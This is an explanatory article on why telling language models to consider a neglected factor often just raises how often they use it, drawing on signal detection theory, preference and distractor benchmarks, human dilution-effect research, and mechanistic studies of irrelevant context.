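# When Telling a Language Model to Consider Neglected Evidence Makes It Overweight Irrelevant Evidence

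## Relevance, weight and threshold: how to tell better judgement from wider use

Large language models often overlook factors that should affect their answer, such as how common a disease is or the evidence against the user's opinion. The usual remedy is to tell the model to consider the neglected factor, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before that message. Such an instruction may make the model better at judging when the factor matters, or it may just make the model bring the factor up more often, whether or not it matters.

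Google had the second outcome in early 2024 with Gemini's image generator. Earlier image generators had tended to draw a narrow range of people, and Google tuned Gemini to show a wider one. The model then showed a range of people even where it made no sense, such as in some historical scenes, and Google switched off images of people while it worked on a fix. Google wrote afterwards that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Tuning is extra training rather than a line in a prompt, so this is only a related case, but a written instruction can go wrong in the same way.

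### What makes evidence relevant

Probability theory has an exact definition of relevance. Take two rival hypotheses, A and B, and a piece of evidence E. The likelihood ratio is P(E | A) / P(E | B), which is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds:

odds of A after the evidence = odds of A before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a patient has either flu or a cold, and the two are equally likely. A symptom four times as common in flu as in colds is diagnostic evidence because it moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, raising the probability of flu from 50% to 80%. Surnames beginning with M are equally common among people with flu and people with colds, so learning that the patient has one leaves the odds at 1:1. The surname is therefore irrelevant (or nondiagnostic) evidence. The weight of a piece of evidence is how far it moves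 the model's answer or stated probability, and the right weight for the surname is zero.

Under this definition, whether a piece of evidence is relevant depends on the question. The same surname could be quite informative about where the patient's grandparents came from. So an instruction like "always consider X" can't establish in advance that X is relevant, and somebody still has to judge that in each case.

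Evidence is irrelevant to a hypothesis if the probability of the hypothesis is the same with it and without it. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested models against this definition by giving them a question with the supporting passage for a different question, then measuring changes in confidence and accuracy. On science questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence fell from 85% to 71%, and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. GPT-4o was affected less, with its confidence falling from 93% to 86% and its accuracy from 73% to 70%. Both models are now old, but the method works for any model. Researchers call such irrelevant text a distractor. People have a related weakness, the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken a judgement that rests on good evidence.

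### Two things an instruction can change

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick faint signals out of noise, and it carries over to this problem with little alteration. It needs two rates:

- H, the hit rate, is how often the model uses the factor in cases where the factor matters.
- FA, the false-alarm rate, is how often the model uses the factor in cases where it does not.

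From these come two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The formulas assume that each case gives the model some amount of apparent reason to use the factor, and that the model uses it whenever that amount passes a threshold. Relevant cases give more reason on average than irrelevant ones, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the model is biased against using the factor, and a negative c means it is biased towards using it. An instruction can increase the distance between the groups, lower the threshold, or do both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System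 Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same formulas to refusals and found that system prompts mostly move the threshold.

The numbers below are invented. They describe a model before it is told to consider some factor, and two possible outcomes of telling it to. The last column assumes equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant cases.

| | H | FA | d′ | c | Right overall |
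|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 75% |
| After: wider use | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | −0.26 | 77.5% |
| After: better judgement | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 0.12 | 87.5% |

In the middle row, the model uses the factor far more often but is almost exactly as good as before at telling when the factor is relevant. Its hit rate rises by 25 points and its false-alarm rate by 20. Judgement improves only in the bottom row, where the hit rate is the same as in the middle row but the false-alarm rate does not rise.

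Cruder scores make the difference harder to see. In the middle row, the threshold goes from too high to slightly too low, while d′ stays at about 1.5. Overall accuracy still rises slightly, and the gap between the two rates, H − FA, rises from 50 points to 55. A reader with only one of those scores could conclude that the instruction had taught the model a little about what is relevant. With d′ at about 1.5, no threshold would get this model much past 78% overall accuracy.

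Wider use can still be worthwhile. If missing a drug interaction is much worse than mentioning one needlessly, a doctor would prefer the middle row to the top one. Whether wider use helps depends on where the model starts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same balanced accuracy for gemma-2-9b (0.65) and Phi-3.5-mini (0.64) on a benchmark about when to call a software tool. But Gemma rarely calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it should not. Telling both to use their tools more would push Gemma in the right direction and Phi in the wrong one.

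Dong and colleagues also deliberately shifted the criterion. They used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activations, and then trained models to imitate their own steered copies. Discriminability did not change significantly. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points whenever a model had started out too reluctant to act. When a model had started out too ready to act, any change in accuracy was either within the margin of error or a drop, in one case of about ten points.

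### A test that can tell the two apart

Someone who wants to correct a model will naturally collect cases in which it overlooked the factor, add the instruction and run the cases again. All of those cases contain relevant evidence, so the test measures only H, and a model that used the factor in every answer would get full marks. H rises from 60% to 85% in both of the "after" rows, so the test gives the same result for each.

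*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants that remember a user's preferences apply them only where they suit the task. For example, a user may like jokes and emojis in everyday chat, but these should stay out of a letter asking a court clerk for more time. The benchmark has ten invented users and 39 formal writing tasks, and people labelled which preferences suit which task. Gemini 3 Pro would have ranked first of the ten models on suitable cases alone, because it applied 89% of the preferences that fitted. But it also applied 86% of those it should have left out, so its d′ works out at 0.11, which is close to no discrimination. All ten models could list the stored preferences perfectly when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the errors.

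The remedy is a crossed design. The tester runs every case with and without the instruction, and half the cases contain relevant evidence while the rest contain irrelevant evidence. The four cells give a hit rate (H) and a false-alarm rate (FA) for each version of the prompt. Sensitivity (d′) rises if the instruction improves judgement, but if it only makes the model use more evidence, relevant or not, the criterion (c) falls and d′ doesn't change.

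The irrelevant cases have to resemble the relevant ones, or the model can tell them apart by topic alone. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) therefore keeps the stored preference and the request identical and changes only the situation. For example, one user, whose stored preference is for single-origin coffee poured by hand and nothing else, wants advice on what to buy at a counter in a market. In one version, the user's wristband has enough credit for the pour-over; in the other, it has only enough for the self-serve urn. The preference is on topic both times, and a classifier given only the preference and the request marked it for use in both versions of 99.4% of the pairs. Lu and colleagues score selectivity (using relevant evidence while leaving irrelevant evidence alone) as the difference between the rates of use in the two versions, so a model that always or never applies the preference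 scores zero.

Dong and colleagues tested each of two tools in each of two conditions. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, and an industrial dehumidifier does the reverse. All four questions require the same knowledge about the tools, so a wrong answer is hard to attribute to missing knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) dropped the factual half of an earlier benchmark out of the same concern, since a model might fail it by lacking a fact rather than by misjudging when the fact applied.

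That earlier benchmark, *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), covers a subject close to Google's trouble with Gemini. Each of its question sets contains 1,000 questions where a difference between social groups should change the answer and 1,000 where it should not. One of its scores resembles H, and the other resembles precision, the share of the model's uses of the factor that were right. Precision is informative, but it changes with the threshold. In the middle row of the invented example, it would fall from 86% to 74% even though d′ is unchanged. Unlike FA, precision also depends on how many irrelevant cases the test contains.

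Yoon and colleagues ran nearly the full crossed design on four models. They compared the default prompt with one that asked the model to include preferences suited to the task and suppress the others. The d′ values below are calculated from their rates.

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% → 85% | 86% → 13% | 0.11 → 2.17 |
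| Claude-4.5 Sonnet | 88% → 85% | 53% → 14% | 1.10 → 2.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% → 87% | 41% → 22% | 1.37 → 1.89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% → 85% | 61% → 41% | 0.87 → 1.27 |

So an instruction can raise discriminability, and for Gemini the increase was very large. But this prompt told models when to hold back as well as when to act, which a plain "consider X" does not. Also, every task was formal, so a model could have improved by following a fixed rule, such as dropping jokes and keeping bold type, without judging each letter individually.

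*PairPref* blocks that shortcut, and its results with newer models are less encouraging. With a stricter prompt, Claude Opus 5 chose the preference-based reply in the wrong situation 3.6% of the time, down from 11.5%. But seven of the eight models also chose it less often in the right situation, so at least part of the change was simply caution. When models wrote their own answers, GPT-6 Astra handled both situations correctly in 27% of pairs with the stricter prompt, up from 18%.

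### Limits of the measure

The formula for d′ assumes that apparent reasons follow two normal curves with the same spread, which is probably false for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three small models answer trivia and other factual questions, and treated the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence that the answer was right. With equal spreads, a plot of z(H) against z(FA) as the threshold moves is a straight line of slope 1. Cacioli's slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84 across the main comparisons.

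This can change whether an instruction appears to improve judgement. Suppose the slope is 0.6 for the invented model and an instruction only lowers its threshold, raising FA to 30%. Its hit rate would then be 76%, and the standard formula would show d′ falling from 1.53 to 1.23 even though its judgement had not changed. If its hit rate were instead 85% at the same FA, its judgement would have improved, but the formula would obscure the improvement. Researchers can avoid both errors by collecting graded confidence instead of yes-or-no uses and comparing the whole curves.

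Cacioli applied the method to factual answers mainly to separate how well a model discriminates from how confidently it responds. Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, differed by only 0.06 in a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads, but by 0.48 in criterion. Instruction tuning had mostly changed how readily the model responded with confidence, though this was an exploratory comparison of a single pair of models. In the same work, a system prompt asking for caution barely shifted the criterion and lowered discriminability by 0.11 to 0.25, so a prompt meant to move the threshold may instead reduce discriminability.

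Both numbers also depend on the cases. A tester could turn the middle row of the invented table into the bottom row, without changing the model, by replacing the irrelevant cases with more obviously irrelevant ones. Comparisons between prompts are therefore safe only when the prompts are run on the same cases. A model's criterion on one test is also a poor guide to its criterion on another. Dong and colleagues found practically no correlation (−0.01) between models' criteria on their questions about physical tools and on the tool-calling benchmark.

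Finally, a d′ calculated from a model's answers may greatly understate the information the model has. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated human from AI textbook summaries almost perfectly, with a median d′ of 3.70. The d′ for the models' own answers was mostly near zero and sometimes negative, meaning that the model judged human texts to be more AI-like than the AI texts. To check whether signal detection theory suits such judgements, Laubrock also changed the share of AI texts stated in the prompt, which should move the criterion but not d′. This held only approximately. A small change in d′ after a new instruction is therefore weak evidence of better or worse judgement, and a low d′ doesn't show that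 the model lacks the information it needs.

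## The effect in people: irrelevant details and the pressure to justify a judgement

In 1981 Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken a sound judgement. They asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. People who knew only the hours drew strong conclusions from them. People who also learned, for example, how many plants the student kept made more moderate predictions, sometimes much more so, although others had rated such details completely irrelevant.

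If good and poor students are equally likely to keep plants, the plants should not affect the prediction. Nisbett and colleagues thought the plants had an effect because people were predicting by resemblance. Someone who studies three hours a week fits the stereotype of a student with bad grades, but houseplants are not part of that stereotype, so adding them weakens the resemblance. If so, the direction of the effect should depend on how well the details fit the stereotype. Peters and Rothbart found in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that irrelevant details that fit can cancel the dilution or even make the prediction more extreme. Other researchers have found dilution in product evaluations and probability judgements, and *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) extends the work to judgements of moral character.

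### Adding the pressure to justify

People who expect to defend a judgement usually take more care over it. Psychologists call this expectation accountability, and earlier experiments by Tetlock and others had found that it made people less attached to first impressions and less overconfident. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, suspected that it would make dilution worse. They thought accountability had helped by getting people to consider more information, which would not improve their judgement if most of that information was irrelevant.

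They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student, Robert, and to estimate how likely a psychotherapy patient, David, was to be a child abuser. Half the undergraduates learned before reading anything that researchers would later interview them about the information they had used, and signed a form allowing a recording. The other half heard that their answers were confidential and that even the experimenter would not know who had given them.

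Each description had four versions. The shortest one for Robert gave only his study time, 3 or 31 hours a week. The second added irrelevant details: his friends think him honest, he plays tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, and he has never dated one person for longer than two months. In the third, the added facts supported the study time, so the Robert who studied 31 hours also found his courses extremely interesting. In the fourth, they contradicted it, so he found most of his courses boring.

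The average grade at their university was about 3.0, and students were instructed to answer 3.0 if nothing in the description was useful. The distance between a prediction and 3.0 shows how much the student concluded from the evidence. Predictions for the 3-hour and 31-hour Roberts were about equally far from 3.0 in opposite directions, so Tetlock and Boettger combined them.

| Robert's description | Distance from 3.0, no interview expected | Distance from 3.0, interview expected |
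|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.575 | 0.62 |
| Hours plus irrelevant details | 0.315 | 0.11 |
| Hours plus supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Hours plus contradicting evidence | 0.175 | 0.075 |

The irrelevant details removed 45% of the distance when students expected no interview and 82% when they did. For the Robert who studied 31 hours a week, the predicted grade was about 3.6 on the hours alone. Adding the irrelevant details lowered it to roughly 3.3 among students who expected no interview, and to roughly 3.1, a nearly average grade, among those who expected to explain themselves in one.

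David's results were much the same. On an 11-point scale, irrelevant details such as his IQ of 110 and his skiing injury cut the average distance from the midpoint from 2.35 to 1.45 without an interview, and from 2.55 to 0.45 with one. Each average comes from only 20 students, and the same students judged both men, so David's case tests new materials on the same sample. But the extra dilution with an interview was statistically significant for both men.

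Tetlock and Boettger counted a detail as irrelevant only if at least 80% of a separate group of students rated it as having no predictive value, and they checked that the details still seemed useless when read together. Even so, playing a bit of tennis might suggest an average student, which would make it reasonable to move a prediction towards the average. They gave another 40 raters the option of saying so, and most still called each detail useless. These checks measured what students believed about relevance, since the experimenters did not compare the details with real grades. They do show that the participants were using details that people like them dismissed when asked directly.

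### Caution does not explain it

People who expect questions might simply be cautious and stay near the middle of the scale whatever the evidence, which would look like dilution in the second row of the table.

The other rows rule this out. When given only the study hours, students who expected an interview were no more moderate than the rest (0.62 against 0.575). When given supporting evidence as well, they made predictions further from the average than the rest did (0.78 against 0.67, and 3.65 against 2.65 for David). They reported slightly less confidence in their predictions overall, but they still made extreme ones when the description supported them.

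Students who expected an interview also appear to have thought harder. Before predicting, all the students spent five minutes writing down their thoughts, and two coders scored these from 1 to 7 for how many interpretations the student considered and how well the student connected them. When students read only the study hours, expecting an interview made no difference to the score. With irrelevant details added, the average was 2.10 for students who expected an interview and 1.50 for the others. Students with higher scores also made more moderate predictions in that condition (a correlation of −0.46).

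The notes show that the effort went into finding uses for facts that raters had considered useless. One student took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and so of poor grades. Another read his short relationships as emotional instability. A third decided that occasional sport meant high energy, which ought to help him. This only partly explains the extra dilution, because controlling for the complexity scores weakened its link with accountability but did not remove it.

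The difference between the rows for contradicting evidence and irrelevant details shrank when students were accountable, from 0.14 to about 0.04 for Robert and from 1.30 to 0.20 for David. It would have grown if more careful thought had made them react more to contradicting evidence and less to irrelevant details. Students who expected an interview treated the skiing injury almost as if it were evidence against their first impression. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability got people to use a wider range of information but "did not make them more discriminating judges of the usefulness of that information".

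### Do listeners assume that every detail matters?

Tetlock and Boettger themselves raised a more charitable reading. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on shared expectations, including that speakers will say relevant things. If a researcher mentions that Robert plays tennis, a reasonable listener may infer that tennis has something to do with his grades. Expecting an interview would strengthen that inference, because the researcher presumably wants to discuss the information provided. On this reading, the experimenter misled students who were sensibly assuming that the details mattered.

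Schwarz and colleagues (1991), in *Base rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, tested this by asking 44 German students to weigh an uninformative description of a person against a base rate, meaning how common the outcome was in the wider group. The students relied more on the description when a psychologist had supposedly written it than when a computer had supposedly drawn it at random. They had less reason to look for a purpose behind a random selection.

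If the presumption of relevance causes dilution, removing that presumption should prevent it. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, told half their participants that some of the information about a product might not be relevant, and the dilution disappeared. But Tetlock and Boettger had also told their students that they might or might not find the information useful, and still found strong dilution. Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, explicitly instructed participants to separate the relevant items from the irrelevant ones. Across three experiments with 259 people, these instructions did not reduce the effect, which disappeared only when participants removed the irrelevant items before judging.

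Kemmelmeier later reanalysed Igou and Bless's data and found weak support, if any, for the conversational account. Igou disputed this in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007). In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) tried to settle the matter by attributing the evidence to witnesses instead of the experimenter. They gave people a summary of a murder case that included the useless information that the defendant took long strides and wore bright clothes. A witness's evidence that he had threatened the victim raised the estimated chance of guilt by 7 points. When another witness also mentioned his strides and clothes, the estimate fell by 1 point instead.

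This is thin evidence for Madsen and colleagues' view that dilution does not depend on conversation. In the version without witnesses, the final estimates were almost the same with and without the useless details (69% and 70%), and the apparent dilution came from a difference in the groups' starting estimates. Jurors may also assume that a court hears testimony for a reason, so using witnesses does not fully remove the presumption that the details are relevant.

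Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger (1996) asked in their title whether dilution was "judgmental bias, conversational convention, or a bit of both", and "a bit of both" still fits the evidence best. Schwarz and colleagues' result is hard to explain unless people care why they are being told something. Kemmelmeier's result is hard to explain if people dilute only because they wrongly presume the items are relevant, since people who sort the items themselves have every chance to drop that presumption. People also dilute in older studies where they judge which container a sample of marbles came from, even though the right answer can be calculated.

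### Auditors

Accountability does not always increase dilution. Auditors are a good test because they have to pick a few warning signs out of a lot of routine information about a client, and they expect others to review their work. Hoffman and Patton (1997) studied this question with auditors in *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*. Irrelevant information does dilute auditors' judgements, but the audit studies of that period found that accountability did not change the size of the effect.

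Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006), in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, found the opposite with internal auditors. Accountability affected both how often they diluted and by how much, though the level of the person they reported to made no significant difference. The studies may conflict because professional auditors already expect someone to check their work, so an experimenter's request for an explanation adds little. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, point out that "accountability" covers who has to answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Two studies that manipulate accountability can therefore differ in most of these conditions.

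The findings on time pressure are more consistent. *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015) summarises earlier work in which dilution was greater among less experienced auditors and high time pressure reduced it. The effect of time pressure fits what Tetlock and Boettger saw in their students' notes, since people need some time to work out what a man's cheerfulness implies about his grades.

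### Expecting an interview and following an instruction

The interview named no factor, so students had to guess what the researchers would ask about, which gave them a reason to have something to say about every detail. An instruction like "consider the base rate" picks out one factor and gives no reason to use the detail about tennis. Another difference is that an interview comes with an audience to please. *Do the Right Thing* simulated a meeting of advertising-agency staff and found that accountability sometimes led managers to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

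On the other hand, an instruction may suggest relevance more strongly than a stray detail does. A person who says "consider the base rate" implies that the base rate matters in this case, which gives the listener a reason to use it even when it is irrelevant.

Fischhoff and Bar-Hillel (1984) studied instructions of this kind in *Focusing techniques*. Their study is the closest human counterpart to correcting a model with a prompt. A standard problem in this research concerns a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Most people put the chance that the cab was Green at 80%, ignoring how rare Green cabs are. If cabs of both colours are equally accident-prone, 15 of every 100 such accidents involve Green cabs, and the witness calls 12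 of those cabs Green. The other 85 involve Blue cabs, and the witness wrongly calls 17 of those Green. The chance that the cab was Green is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%.

Focusing techniques draw attention to the neglected number. One is to ask people what they would answer if they knew only the proportion of Green cabs. Another is to have them solve the problem with several proportions, such as 2%, 98% and 15%. Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1984) report in *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems* that these techniques moved the typical answer closer to the right one. But the experiments also included two problems that looked like the cab problem and in which people should have ignored the supposed base rate. The techniques changed the answers to those problems just as effectively, making them worse.

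Fischhoff and Bar-Hillel got similar effects by simply telling people to "attend to all the information". They concluded that the techniques "merely encourage the use of whatever information is presented" and do not improve people's understanding of base rates. If they had tested only the cab problem, the techniques would have seemed to work.

Lichtenstein and MacGregor tried to teach the understanding instead. They gave 305 volunteers, mostly college students, two problems that required the base rate, with help on the first problem only. Asking people to list the factors they should consider had no effect. Of those given a fill-in-the-blanks calculation, about 40% came close to the right answer on the first problem, but they did no better than the control group on the second. A seven-page tutorial on why and how to combine the base rate with the other number in the problem did best, with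 42% close to the right answer on the first problem and 31% on the second. Because both problems required the base rate, the experiment could not show whether the tutorial also taught people when to leave one out.

### Considering the opposite

The short instruction to consider the opposite has a better record. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that many biases come from people's failure to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They had people evaluate new evidence on a social issue they already had views about in one experiment, and test an impression of someone's personality in another. In both, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be fair and unbiased.

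The same instruction reduces anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just heard. In a real-world setting, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had experts list arguments against a suggested value, and the value then had less influence on their estimates.

The instruction to "consider the opposite" is more specific than an instruction to pay attention. People have to produce reasons why their current answer might be wrong, and can then judge whether those reasons are any good. This may be why it works better than asking people to be unbiased, which doesn't tell them what to do. But people in these experiments were leaning in a known direction for a poor reason, so they needed a push the other way. The experiments don't show that people would keep a well-founded belief after the same instruction.

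People can also overcorrect, so that a remedy for one error produces the opposite error. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) brought certain personality traits to people's minds in what seemed to be an unrelated task, then had them judge someone. Judgements ordinarily shifted towards those traits, but they shifted away when the researchers reminded people of the earlier task. Strack and colleagues attributed this to people correcting for the task's influence. People who were reminded knew that the task might have swayed them, but not by how much, so they had to guess how far to adjust.

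## How irrelevant text changes a model's answer

Irrelevant text can change a language model's answer even when nobody has told the model to consider it. Models have this weakness before they are instructed to consider any factor, so it matters how large the weakness is in current models and what causes it.

### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early and much-copied test in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They added one irrelevant sentence, just before the question, to each of 100 school arithmetic problems that models of the time could solve. In one problem, Claire will be 20 in two years and Jessica is six years older than Claire, so Jessica is now 24. The added sentence compares Jessica's age with that of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer.

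Codex, an OpenAI model, solved 95% of the original problems when it reasoned step by step, but only 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. Each problem had many versions, and Codex solved every version it was given for only 6 of the 100 problems. It solved 63.1% of versions when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem, and 80.7% when the sentence was off topic, such as one about a person's shoe size.

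Shi and colleagues then told the model: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the extra sentences. They also tried the instruction on two sets of ordinary problems, where ignoring too much would lower accuracy. Accuracy went from 60.3% to 58.8% on one set and from 77.6% to 78.7% on the other, so the instruction did no clear harm. It did fairly well in this test, which is close to the crossed design, but it told the model to leave things out, which is the opposite of telling it to consider something.

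The wrong answers also show that irrelevant text can lead to different kinds of errors. In another problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so a year's soap costs $48. The irrelevant sentence is about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With one style of prompt, the model used 10 months as the interval between Maria's soap purchases and answered $960. With another, it repeated the sentence about the neighbour but never used the 10. It multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, as if each bar lasted one month.

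The $960 answer is misuse because the model treated the irrelevant sentence as evidence about Maria. The $96 answer looks more like disturbance. The model didn't use the sentence in its calculation, but it still failed at something it could do when the sentence was absent.

### Newer models

Most newer models still do well on school arithmetic problems when an irrelevant sentence is added. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which covers this and other distractions, found that only GPT-4o mini's accuracy collapsed when such a sentence was added.

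Results on logic puzzles are similar. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) adds increasing numbers of irrelevant rules to puzzles that always require the same four deductions. Most of the open-weight models stayed stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and at least three still answered everything correctly with 128, but one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model dropped to 65% with 64. Among the larger models in *QMFOL* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 lost relatively little accuracy as the number of irrelevant rules rose to 20. Adding 600 tokens of filler instead of rules barely affected even the most fragile model, so the rules' content reduced accuracy, not their length.

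Models do worse on other tasks. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of distractor to eleven benchmarks: random documents, random chat histories, and passages a language model wrote to resemble the question. These are some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Task | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Question-like passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
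| Questions that need several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Questions that test for social bias | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Retail customer service with tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

Random documents lowered scores on these tasks by only a few points, while question-like passages lowered them by up to 51. Lee and colleagues removed any passages that helped with the question, but a passage written to look relevant is closer to misleading evidence than to an unrelated remark. They attribute the fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on the social-bias questions to random content, but in their results that fall appears only with the question-like passages. Random chat did lower scores severely in customer service, perhaps because a chat history looks like part of the customer's conversation.

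Lee and colleagues also tried a prompt designed to help models find and use information in large collections of text. They ran it on three smaller open models with each kind of distractor. In seven of the nine comparisons, the average score changed by less than 7%, up or down. The prompt didn't include an instruction to ignore irrelevant text, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier gain on arithmetic.

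Irrelevant context can also make models get facts wrong that they had previously answered correctly. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) reports how many correct answers about public companies became wrong after models received irrelevant context. For one group of questions about founding years, GPT-5 was right about 58% of the time without context, and half of those correct answers (±17 percentage points) became wrong with it. In a group where Claude Sonnet 4 had been right about half the time, 57% of its correct answers became wrong. Some of the original correct answers may have been lucky guesses that the models would have missed on a second attempt anyway.

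Training can reduce the problem. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, irrelevant documents cut factual scores by 30–40%. After training on examples with irrelevant context, the drop was 10%.

### "Computers are useful"

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced how irrelevant text interferes with a model's internal processing. Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", which the model should complete with "Berlin". A model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The researchers put various short texts before the sentence and measured how the logit for "Berlin" changed.

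If the score for "Berlin" changes by *x* and the score for another word stays the same, the odds of "Berlin" against that word change by a factor of e^*x*. This factor works much like a likelihood ratio. The last column below shows it, and for irrelevant text it should be 1.

| Text placed in front | Change in score for "Berlin" | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 | 122 |
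| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 | 6.0 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 | 0.07 |

The longer sentence about computers lowers the score for "Berlin" almost as much as the false claim about Munich does, even though only the false claim suggests a different capital.

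As a model processes text, its layers add associated information to its representation of each word. Kukreja and colleagues found that the layers did this for "Germany" just as strongly when the irrelevant sentence was present, so the sentence didn't weaken the model's recall of facts about Germany. But the layers did the same for "Computers", so the model also held information about computers.

Attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, then copy some of that information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. To check this, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the content that a head read at one position without changing how strongly the head attended to it. The head's output shifted towards the replacement word, as expected if the head copies what it reads.

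Another set of heads is already quite selective. When the answer should be a city, these heads attend strongly to a city name in the prompt and hardly at all to unrelated filler. But the irrelevant text still affects the answer through other heads.

Kukreja and colleagues call these intrusion heads. Without the extra sentence, they attend to the question. With it, some of their attention moves to the extra sentence, and their support for "Berlin" weakens. Kukreja and colleagues measured what each head contributed from the extra sentence separately from what it contributed from the rest of the prompt. The contribution from the extra sentence promoted words related to computers but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because the heads contributed less from the question about the capital of Germany. The outcome resembles the dilution effect in people.

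If these heads cause much of the loss in accuracy, blocking their attention to the added text should reverse much of it. Kukreja and colleagues selected about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, and blocked their attention from the final position to the added text. They chose the heads using simple factual questions, then tested the same heads on two sets of arithmetic problems, questions about Wikipedia passages, and questions about medical abstracts. Blocking attention recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text, ranging from 48.5% to 63.3% across the tasks.

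The block also preserved most of the benefit of helpful context, unlike broader repairs. Blocking about twenty heads, including some that also read useful context, recovered only 30.5%. In another experiment, Kukreja and colleagues reset the output of every attention head in the middle layers to its value without the added text. This recovered 41–90% of the lost score for the right answer, but when the added text was helpful, it removed 45–87% of the gain.

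These results come from old and fairly small open models. The four in the main tests are base models with about 7 billion parameters each. Because they have had no instruction tuning, the results provide little evidence about how an instruction would change the process. The same heads may also matter less in larger models. The repair requires someone to mark which part of the prompt is context, so it does not enable the model to judge relevance.

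### When a model reasons from irrelevant text

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) separated the effect of extra text from the effect of text that looks relevant by giving Llama-3.3-70B thousands of arithmetic problems with several kinds of added clause.

| Added clause | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| Neutral description without numbers | 94.1% |
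| Neutral description with numbers | 89.8% |
| Plausible but irrelevant clause with the same numbers | 78.0% |

The plausible clauses read like a natural part of the problem but don't affect the correct answer. They lowered accuracy by 17 points, while neutral clauses of about the same length and with the same numbers lowered it by only 5, so most of the drop came from how the model interpreted the plausible clauses. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell further with plausible clauses, from 85.9% to 55.6%.

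According to Qu and Gomes, Llama solves such problems in stages. It strips away details of the story, plans which operations to perform, puts in the numbers and then calculates. To find the stage that fails, they took problems that the model solved with a neutral clause but not with a plausible one. They copied the model's internal representation of the neutral version into its run on the plausible version. Copying before layer 22 of 80 fully restored the model's support for the right answer, but by layer 36 it restored only 10%. The model plans its operations between those layers, so the plausible clause had corrupted the plan, which the later arithmetic then carried out.

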